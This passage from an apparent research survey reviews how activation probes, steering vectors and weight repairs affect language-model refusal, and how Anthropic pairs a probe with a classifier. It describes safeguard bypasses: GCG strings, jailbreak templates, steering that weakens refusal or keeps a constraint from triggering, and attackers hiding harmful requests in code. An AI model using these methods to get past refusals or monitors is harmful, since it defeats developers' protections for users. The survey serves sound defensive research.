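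The probes worked about as well on the later versions as on the pretrained models. On the pretrained models, they scored a random unsafe XSTest prompt above a random safe one 88% to 93% of the time. On the later versions, this figure changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a second benchmark that Tsatsos didn't use for training, the equivalent figure changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points.

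This happened even though fine-tuning had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. Suppose the average unsafe activation lies 2 units from the average safe one along the x-axis, and the probe measures only x. A 30-degree rotation changes this difference from (2, 0) to (1.73, 1). The probe still measures 1.73 of the 2 units, or 87%, which is enough to separate two compact groups. On the DeepSeek models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the rotation alone would predict. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

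The threshold is less reliable than the direction. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in OR-Bench on the pretrained models, and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models. A facet of the Safety Polytope also has a direction and a threshold, so a developer might be able to keep the direction after an update but would need to recalibrate the threshold.

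Tsatsos measured only detection. Correcting activations along the old direction would probably be somewhat less precise after fine-tuning. If the true direction has rotated by 30 degrees, moving an activation 1 unit along the old direction moves it 0.87 units along the new one and 0.5 units at right angles to it. The movement at right angles does nothing for safety and could disturb something else.

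Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder than reusing it on a fine-tuned version of the original. This normally requires new labelled examples, but *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes attempts to move probes between models from different companies or of different sizes using only unlabelled text. Very simple probes with no settings to tune transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression.

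### Where the activations move

A constraint on the answer may be harder to reuse than a probe on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred between pretrained and fully trained models with little loss when they read the text's own tokens, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. SaP and BarrierSteer correct activations while the model writes, so if probes for harm transfer the way probes for authorship did, both methods work where old probes are least reliable.

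Reinforcement learning seems to move activations less than supervised fine-tuning does. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations were almost identical to the pretrained models', with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) also found little drift when they trained Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. They tracked the average direction of the activations for each of 1,000 visual concepts. These directions rotated by about 13 degrees in the last layer (a cosine distance of about 0.026) and hardly moved in the four earlier layers they tracked, so a constraint in the middle of this model would have needed little adjustment.

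Those concepts were things visible in pictures rather than kinds of harm. An average can also hide a large change in one concept. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a small text model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Most of the 18 mathematical concepts they tracked stayed nearly the same, but in the last layer the activations for "minute" became clearly more concentrated. This training was also light, raising accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, and a longer run could move activations further.

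### The edit stays but the behaviour returns

Glass and colleagues stored a steering edit in a model's weights, as described earlier, and then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data to see whether the edit survived. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse less often, and another made their answers shorter. The table gives averages over the five models.

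| Measurement | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

To measure how much of the edit's effect remained, they used

share kept = (R_original − R_fine-tuned) / (R_original − R_edited),

where R is the refusal rate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so it kept (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%, of the effect. On average, the models kept 31% of the refusal edit's effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after RLHF. The models varied widely under supervised fine-tuning, from one that kept none of the effect to one that kept 56%.

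Refusal returned even though fine-tuning left the edit almost entirely in place. Across all the runs, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of what the edit had changed, and never as much as 2%. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but almost none of that change restored the original pattern.

Fine-tuning can restore a behaviour without reversing the edit that removed it, because a model may have more than one way to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to at least 1, and a harmful request normally produces 1 from the first and 0.3 from the second. An edit that sets the first signal to 0 leaves a total of 0.3, so the model complies. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal can then strengthen the second signal until it reaches 1 by itself. The model refuses again, although the first signal is still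 0. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the behaviour returned in any of their models, so they don't know whether fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism or built a new one.

They attribute the loss of the effect to how strongly the training data opposed the edit. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which directly taught the models to refuse. The RLHF run used only the prompts from its dataset, and a reward model gave harmful answers low scores. A model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward, which probably weakened the pressure to refuse. The two runs also used different datasets and settings, so the gap between 31% and 98% doesn't show that RLHF in general preserves steering better.

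The experiment is also only indirect evidence about safety constraints, because the edit reduced refusals and fine-tuning that weakened it made the models safer. A developer worries instead that an update will weaken an intervention that adds safety. Glass and colleagues expect that steering again along the old direction would fail once the model produced the behaviour in another way, but they didn't test this.

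If they are right, keeping a constraint outside the weights wouldn't fully protect it. Fine-tuning can't change a separate polytope or barrier, but it could teach the model to produce harmful answers from activations that the constraint classifies as safe. Confirming that the constraint was intact would therefore show little about whether it still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour after every update. They also prefer steering at run time to a stored edit, because a developer can recompute the steering vector.

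### Is a new vector better than the old one?

Recomputing the vector isn't always the best choice. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared old and new refusal directions in a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. They strengthened each direction by changing one layer's weights, then attacked the model with GCG, which searches for character strings that defeat refusal.

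| Direction strengthened | Layer | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31% |
| From the original model | Where the original model's direction was found | 20% |
| From the original model | Where the fine-tuned model's direction was found | 4% |
| From the fine-tuned model | Where the fine-tuned model's direction was found | 25% |

The old direction worked much better than the new one, but only at the new layer. A model that has partly lost its refusals may give a poorer estimate of the refusal direction than the model it was fine-tuned from. However, this result comes from only one model. Against another attack, which changes how the model picks its tokens, the old direction slightly raised the success rate, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Without the usual chat formatting, it lowered the rate from 18.4% to 10.8%.

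Chhabra and colleagues built a repair method, SPECTRA, on this result. It first finds the directions in a layer's output that harmful prompts use most. It then strengthens refusal only to the extent that the output lies in those directions:

h ← h + α(r · Πh)r,

where h is the layer's output, r is the old refusal direction, α is the strength, and Π removes everything outside the directions that harmful prompts use. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8), α is 0.5, and harmful prompts use only the x-axis. An output of (2, 0) then moves to (2.36, 0.48), while an output of (0, 2) stays where it is.

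AlphaSteer avoids the directions that harmless prompts use, whereas SPECTRA selects the ones that harmful prompts use. The two kinds of prompt share many directions, so SPECTRA's design alone can't guarantee that harmless answers stay the same. In experiments, Chhabra and colleagues found that refusals increased greatly and false refusals changed negligibly.

### A new safety network for each model

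HyperSafe gives each fine-tuned model its own detector, without changing the model's weights or steering its activations. The detector is a small network with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model. It reads the model's activations on the prompt at 12 layers and computes a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

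Training a detector for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained a network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the detector's weights. They first fine-tuned copies of a model on different datasets and trained a detector for each copy. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict each copy's detector from that copy's average activations at each layer. For a new fine-tuned model, an engineer runs 50 prompts from the model's field, averages the activations and gets a detector from one pass through the hypernetwork. This step needs no harmful examples, although training the hypernetwork does. Each family of models needs its own hypernetwork.

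Aliev and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned on datasets they had not used to train the hypernetwork. The table shows averages over 12 of these for each model family. BeaverTails, AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests.

| Measurement | Llama-3-8B, without → with HyperSafe | Qwen2-7B, without → with HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 22.4% → 0.1% | 19.2% → 0.1% |
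| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 23.3% → 0.0% | 18.6% → 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 22.2% → 0.0% | 30.8% → 0.1% |
| Task accuracy | 69.3% → 68.5% | 73.0% → 72.8% |

These rates are lower than those of the original safety-trained models, which gave harmful answers to about 4% of BeaverTails requests, so HyperSafe adds a stricter filter rather than returning the model to its earlier state. Some losses are also not visible in the average. For example, Llama's accuracy on a news classification task fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, presumably because the detector blocked harmless articles.

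The benchmarks contain mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and none of the tests measures over-refusal.

HyperSafe did better than Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter version of the prompt classifier mentioned earlier. Llama Guard let through 6.5% of AdvBench requests and 6.7% of HEx-PHI requests, while HyperSafe let through almost none. The gap was far larger on BeaverTails (53.6% against 0.1%), but HyperSafe had been trained on other examples from that dataset.

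Two further results suggest that the detector doesn't need to match the model closely to stop harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues took detectors made for LoRA versions of four Llama models and used them on fully fine-tuned versions. Harmful answers fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. When they replaced the 50 prompts from the model's own field with general ones, the detectors still protected against harmful requests, but accuracy fell by more than two points on some tasks. Tailoring the detector seems to matter more for avoiding needless refusals than for stopping harmful requests. This fits Tsatsos's results, in which old probes still ranked prompts well but flagged more harmless ones.

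### Steering the reasoning with words

The loss of safety from reasoning training can be large. On Hades, a benchmark of image-based attacks, the success rate was 19% against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method for restoring safety in such models while they run.

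SafeThink checks each step of the model's written reasoning with Llama Guard 3. If the safety score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again. Ghosal and colleagues call this steering, but it inserts text rather than editing activations. Like a constraint, it acts only on a violation and aims to keep the score above the threshold rather than maximize it.

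Across the models tested, SafeThink lowered the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, was 63.5% with and without it. SafeThink added about 0.3 seconds to an average answer time of about 7.6 seconds. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep later steps safe.

Another experiment helps explain why such a short phrase can work. Ghosal and colleagues let three models under attack generate up to 20 alternatives for the next step and kept the safest. Two attempts were enough to reach the safety threshold on average with the phrase, while even the best of 20 fell short without it. Reasoning training had therefore left the models able to continue safely but very unlikely to do so under attack. A steering vector might bring out the same ability through the activations, though this experiment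 didn't try one.

Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using the same four benchmarks they used for evaluation. GPT-4 suggested candidates after seeing unsafe reasoning from those benchmarks, and the researchers selected the one that did best on 500 examples from them. They didn't report attacks designed to get past the phrase or Llama Guard.

### Repairing the weights instead

A developer can also restore lost safety by changing the weights. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, take a safety-trained model's weights and subtract those of a copy that has lost its safety through further training. The result is a "safety vector", a set of weight changes rather than a direction in the activations. They compute it once for each model architecture and add it to any fine-tuned model of that type.

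Adding the whole vector could damage what the model has learned, so EnchTable scales it twice. The first factor is

α = β × (size of the fine-tuning change) / (size of the safety vector).

When β has its usual value of 0.1, α scales the safety vector to a tenth of the size of the fine-tuning change. For example, if the fine-tuning change has a size of 10 and the safety vector has a size of 4, α is 0.25 and the scaled safety vector has a size of 1. The second factor, e^−s, varies by layer because the score s measures how much the two overlap in that layer. A layer with no overlap keeps the full scaled vector, and a layer with a score of 1 keeps 37% of it.

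The table shows the results for three models built on Llama-3-8B, with the safety vector added only to the small neural networks in the middle layers.

| Model's field | Unsafe answers, before → after | Task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% → 1.9% | 67.4% → 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% → 0.6% | 59.7% → 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% → 0.2% | 73.7% → 73.8% |

For comparison, Meta's safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time. The repair was less complete on a model built from Mistral, where unsafe answers fell from 64.8% to 15.0%. When jailbreaks misrepresented the purpose of a request, the repaired code and mathematics models still gave unsafe answers roughly 25% to 45% of the time, down from over 80% before the repair.

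EnchTable changes the model's weights, so it needs no extra component at run time, whereas SafeThink needs a second language model and HyperSafe needs its detector. But EnchTable also needs the pretrained model's weights and a safety-trained model with the same architecture, which a company working with a closed model wouldn't have.

Wu and colleagues describe EnchTable as "orthogonal to inference-time alignment", which they say includes activation steering, and suggest using the two together for more complete protection. They compared EnchTable with two defences that act while the model runs, a protective prompt and a method that favours safe tokens, but didn't combine it with either of them or with activation steering. The jailbreaks that got past the repair would be the natural place to look for a benefit from combining them, since the repaired models already handled most plain requests.

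## Can steering weaken the safety that training gave the model?

Steering can weaken safety training even when its purpose is harmless. For example, adding a vector to make a model answer in a particular format can also make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The clearest evidence comes from vectors applied to every token, so it applies only partly to constraints that act only on violations.

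### Harmless vectors, harmful answers

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it as a developer might to make a product more useful. They used two vectors, both computed from harmless instructions. The first made the models more compliant and came from 100 instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. The second made the models write JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and came from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON.

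The compliance vector lowered the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused from 18% to 1%. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

The steering vectors also weakened refusal. On 400 plainly worded HarmBench requests, the compliance vector raised attack success on Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%. An attack program that repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's answers succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The program had no access to the vectors or the activations.

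The compliance result isn't very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is the better test, since JSON has nothing to do with safety, but the evidence for it is less consistent. Xiong and colleagues also used two automated judges to measure how often the models refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Each cell below gives the refusal rate without steering, with the compliance vector and with the JSON vector.

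| Model | Small refusal classifier | Language model trained as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85% / 79% / 75% | 90% / 83% / 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% / 11% / 23% | 86% / 30% / 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% / 53% / 70% | 90% / 68% / 85% |

The two judges gave very different refusal rates even for Llama-3 without steering. Both recorded fewer refusals with either vector on every model, but the second judge recorded a drop of only 3 to 5 points with the JSON vector. Steering towards JSON probably weakens refusal, but the measured size of the effect depends heavily on which judge is used.

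### Some vectors make a model safer

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of vectors on six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The nine vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, openness and short-sightedness. The researchers applied each vector at several strengths and in both directions, and sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates.

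On plain requests, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points. With the templates, the changes often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. But steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less successful, so a trait's name doesn't reliably predict how steering towards it affects safety.

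General-knowledge scores again gave little warning, mostly changing by less than five points.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found that cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction better predicted how a steering vector would affect safety. They computed the refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors with negative similarity to it raised attack success, while those with positive similarity lowered attack success.

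Steering a model for an unrelated purpose could weaken its refusals enough for a jailbreak to succeed. Suppose the model refuses when an activation's dot product with the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8) is at least 1. A harmful request produces the activation (1, 1), whose dot product with r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the model refuses. Now a developer adds the vector (1, −1) to the activation to improve formatting. This changes the dot product by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, to 1.2, and the model still refuses. A weak jailbreak that lowers the dot product by 0.3, to 1.1, also fails by itself. With both changes, the dot product is 0.9 and the model complies.

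Adding αv changes the position by α(v · r). This would explain why a vector can look harmless on plain requests and still make jailbreaks much more successful, since the change removes some of the margin that a jailbreak has to overcome.

With the template that dictates the start of the answer, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors on the five models above 3 billion parameters. On the 3B model it explained only 2%, though it explained much more there with the other template and with plain requests. Each of these figures is based on about nine vectors. The larger Qwen models were also more sensitive to this overlap. Lowering a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction by 0.1 added about 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength on the 32B model, compared with about 13 on the 7B model.

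If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should solve the problem. The formula is

v′ = v − (v · r)r.

In the example, removing the overlap gives (1, −1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), which is perpendicular to r and leaves the position at 1.4. But in the experiments, removing the overlap typically shrank the changes in attack success by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen 14B with the first template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. So although overlap predicts the harm, removing it prevents only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that avoids one can still disturb the others. Later layers may also turn part of the corrected vector back into a change that weakens refusal.

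Steering may also weaken safety by changing how an answer starts. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either a refusal or an answer. A JSON answer opens with a bracket, whereas a refusal often opens with an apology, and the model tends to continue as it began.

### Even random vectors can do it

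Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that adding random vectors could also break refusal, even though a random vector has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. They tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and counted incoherent answers as safe.

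The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations gives a range of 1–13%. The first version also found that steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, which stand for recognisable concepts, raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The later version calls their potential for harm "comparable" to that of random vectors.

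The vectors in these experiments were large. Korznikov and colleagues tested vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as an average activation, and their main tests used 1.5 or 2 times. A shift of that size could disrupt many of the model's computations at once, including refusal. The experiments are therefore better evidence that large shifts weaken refusal than that small corrections would.

Screening steering vectors for safety looks difficult. One of the most harmful features represented "brand identity", which a reviewer would be unlikely to ban. Hundreds of the 1,000 features tested each made the model comply with at least five harmful requests, but none worked on half of the requests. A feature's success on one request was also a poor predictor of its success on another, so a developer can't establish that a vector is safe by testing it on a few harmful prompts.

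### Repairing the vector

One simple fix is to include examples of safe behavior in the data used to compute the vector. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On Llama-3, plain harmful requests succeeded 36% of the time with the original vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. When the program rewrote the requests, the rates were 93%, 76% and 73%. The new vector still lowered refusals of harmless requests, from 2% to 1%, though there was little room for improvement. This was a preliminary test on one model.

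Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for the harmful part of a steering vector instead of assuming that it lay along the usual refusal direction. Their method learns the one direction whose removal from the vector best preserves refusal of harmful requests, while keeping the vector's intended effect nearly the same and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. Adjustable weights enforce these two limits, much as λ does in Safe RLHF.

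They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness against plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had not used in training. The table gives average attack success.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
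| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned direction worked much better than the standard refusal direction, which supports the idea that the standard direction is only part of the mechanism. The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. On both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the repaired vectors than with no steering, because the training objective also rewards refusal beyond the original level and so makes them partly safety vectors.

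That extra safety came with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. With both limits in place, refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's across all the vectors and models Li and Kasneci tested. When they dropped both limits for one vector on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

### Repairing the layer

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the part of the model that receives the vector. Supervised Transcoder Replacement swaps the small neural network in one layer for a transcoder, a wider network that does a similar job but uses only a few of its internal features at a time. Steering then acts on those features, in the hope that a feature for the target behaviour will overlap less with refusal than the original activations do.

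The researchers trained the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The training aimed to make the vector produce the target behaviour, the steered model answer harmful requests as the original model does, and the model behave normally when steering is off. They then froze the transcoder, discarded the vector and fitted ordinary steering methods to the modified model.

The target was again corrigibility, and the vectors were trained only for that. On 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training, attack success fell from 42.46% on the original Gemma-3-4B to 14.42% on the modified one, and from 34.97% to 12.91% on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success also fell while the preference for corrigible answers rose from 74.1% to 84.7%, so the protection didn't come from weaker steering.

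This resembles KL-then-steer, which trained a model to answer harmless prompts normally under random steering vectors. Yu and colleagues also trained on harmful requests, so they protected refusal directly. But their repair replaces part of the model's weights, so it is no longer post-hoc. The temporary vector also had the same target as the final ones, so it is unclear how well one transcoder would protect against a vector with a different target.

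### The cost to ordinary answers

Steering can also damage answers that have nothing to do with safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. It scored how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept, and combined 11 measures of side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusal and jailbreaks. No activation method on either model made the answers express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without causing more side effects.

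Prompting did much better than simple steering vectors. On the 2B model, prompting raised concept expression by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A standard steering vector raised expression by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Applying the same vector to prompts in four other languages more than doubled the loss of relevance, to 0.61. Methods that learn their interventions by gradient descent generally did better than simple vectors, and some surpassed prompting on concept expression alone.

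The methods that adapted the correction to each activation didn't beat prompting either. They included one that varies its strength from token to token and one that, like BarrierSteer, follows the gradient of a learned barrier function.

These results are a good reason to use a prompt to set a format or a topic. They are weaker evidence against a constraint used for defence, because the test gave all 11 side effects equal weight and judged success by whether a concept appeared in the answer. An attacker can also try to override a prompt, and a prompt's effect can fade in long inputs, as it did in Lowet and Kurzeja's tests.

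### Correcting only some tokens

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared constant steering with two methods that act only when an activation crosses a boundary. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion.

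Let p be a token's position along the honesty direction and m the boundary between dishonest and honest activations. If p is at least m, both conditional methods don't move the token. If p is below m, the first method moves it to a fixed target, and the second reflects it across the boundary, to 2m − p at normal strength. With m = 2 and a target of 3, a token at 1.5 moves to 3 under the first method and to 2.5 under the second. A token at 2.5 stays where it is under both, but constant steering with a shift of 2 would move it to 4.5.

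All three methods largely restored the wanted behaviour. At the best layers on Llama, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. The researchers chose settings that kept coherence high, so single answers differed little in fluency. However, constant steering reduced general abilities most, and in conversations of 5 to 10 turns it made the model repeat itself heavily, both within answers and across turns. The conditional methods caused much less repetition.

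Reflection preserved abilities best. The fixed target did nearly as well but reduced Llama's abilities when steering it towards honesty, possibly because tiny differences near the boundary of 2 have a large effect. The fixed target moves a token at 1.99 to 3 but leaves one at 2.01 unchanged, whereas reflection moves the first token only to 2.01. Activation capping also avoids the jump because it moves an activation only as far as its floor.

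The same honesty direction, taken from the aligned model, restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. This is some evidence that a conditional correction can help when training has failed, at least if the developer can extract the direction from an aligned version of the model.

### Do conditional constraints avoid the problem?

A conditional constraint avoids much of the harm to ordinary answers because it leaves most activations unchanged. Whether it weakens trained refusal depends on the direction of its corrections and on which requests trigger them.

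A constraint that pushes towards refusal overlaps positively with the refusal direction, so evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that it will lower attack success and raise false refusals. A constraint with another purpose, such as honesty or a steady character, could have a positive or negative overlap. Lu and colleagues found that capping activations along the Assistant Axis reduced harmful answers, but this doesn't show that constraints along other directions are safe. SaP's loss does not require its corrections to preserve refusal.

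How often the constraint acts matters mainly for harmful requests, so a constraint that rarely acts on ordinary traffic can still weaken safety. Suppose that applying its correction to every request would raise attack success from 10% to 30%. If the constraint acts on a random 5% of harmful requests, attack success rises only to 11%. If it acts on 90% of them, because jailbreaks tend to push activations over its boundary, attack success rises to 28%.

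Steering can weaken refusal even when the size of the correction depends on the activation. Xiong and colleagues' JSON method moved each activation to a set position along the JSON direction, and it still weakened refusal, although it didn't change activations already at that position.

### When the trigger is wrong

If a conditional constraint misses a harmful request, it leaves the activations unchanged, and the model's trained refusal works as well as it would without the constraint. This is an advantage over a constant vector, which weakens or strengthens refusal whether or not harm has been detected.

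False alarms are harder to dismiss because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the trigger catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 harmful and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of corrections affect harmless requests. A correction's effect on a harmless answer therefore matters as much as its effect on an attack. Users would notice a needless refusal but might miss a slightly wrong calculation. Some of SaP's corrections also made answers incoherent.

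A constraint that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it does so on 0.1% of tokens and the errors are independent, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one unnecessary correction. That chance would be lower in practice because real errors tend to cluster in the same answers. But a per-token error rate still makes a constraint look more precise than it is, so developers need to measure false alarms per answer.

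Steering for another purpose can also stop a safety constraint from triggering. In the dot-product example, suppose a constraint flags any activation whose position along r is above 1. The formatting vector lowers the jailbroken request from 1.1 to 0.9, and this shift stops both the model from refusing and the constraint from acting. Xiong and colleagues found signs of such a shift in a two-dimensional map of Llama-3's activations, where about 60% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under either vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is only illustrative.

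A developer could reduce this risk by placing the constraint's trigger before the layer where steering begins, or by fitting the constraint's boundary to steered activations. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the steering vector, its strength or its layers change. During those tests, the developer should also measure how often the constraint still detects the attacks.

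## What do AI companies combine in practice?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run probes on the activations of publicly available, safety-trained models. In the systems they describe in most detail, a probe flags suspicious text and a second check helps decide whether to block it. No known public report describes a company correcting activations in a live product to make its answers safer. The closest case is a hidden safeguard that Anthropic announced in June 2026 and replaced within days.

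### Anthropic's two-stage check

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate classifiers that read the prompt and the answer as text, with no probe. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, so its engineers could respond to a new threat by changing the constitution.

Attackers got past these classifiers by scattering a harmful request through computer code, or by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this harder with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so they looked for a way to screen traffic first using little compute.

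Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations at every layer, for every token. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum of them. They estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

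Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_i / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. In a harmful exchange, training then largely ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless one, it heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

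When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It then computes 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, and refuses if the result exceeds a set limit. For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so the answer would continue if the limit were 0. The system does not change the activations.

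The probe alone let roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts by human attackers succeed, at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That nearly matched the Haiku classifier, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. This is direct evidence that a probe can complement another safeguard, though that safeguard was a second detector rather than alignment training.

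### The cost of a two-stage check

Let the cost of running the Haiku classifier on one exchange be 1. In an earlier design without a probe, a language model a third as expensive screened everything and passed on about 10%. The average cost was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%, which gives

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

The probe therefore cut the compute needed for the check by a factor of about eight. The 40-fold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues also report compares the final system with the original single classifier, so it includes gains from a more efficient classifier model and from having a first stage of any kind. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining compute overhead at about 1%.

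The second stage also protects users from the probe's mistakes. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated 55,000 of every million exchanges and the system refused about 500. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have caused 110 times as many refusals. Some of the 500 refused requests were presumably harmful rather than false alarms.

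| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading prompt and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in safety. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two serious jailbreaks, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe helped. The improvement in the refusal rate is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

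### Google's probes for Gemini

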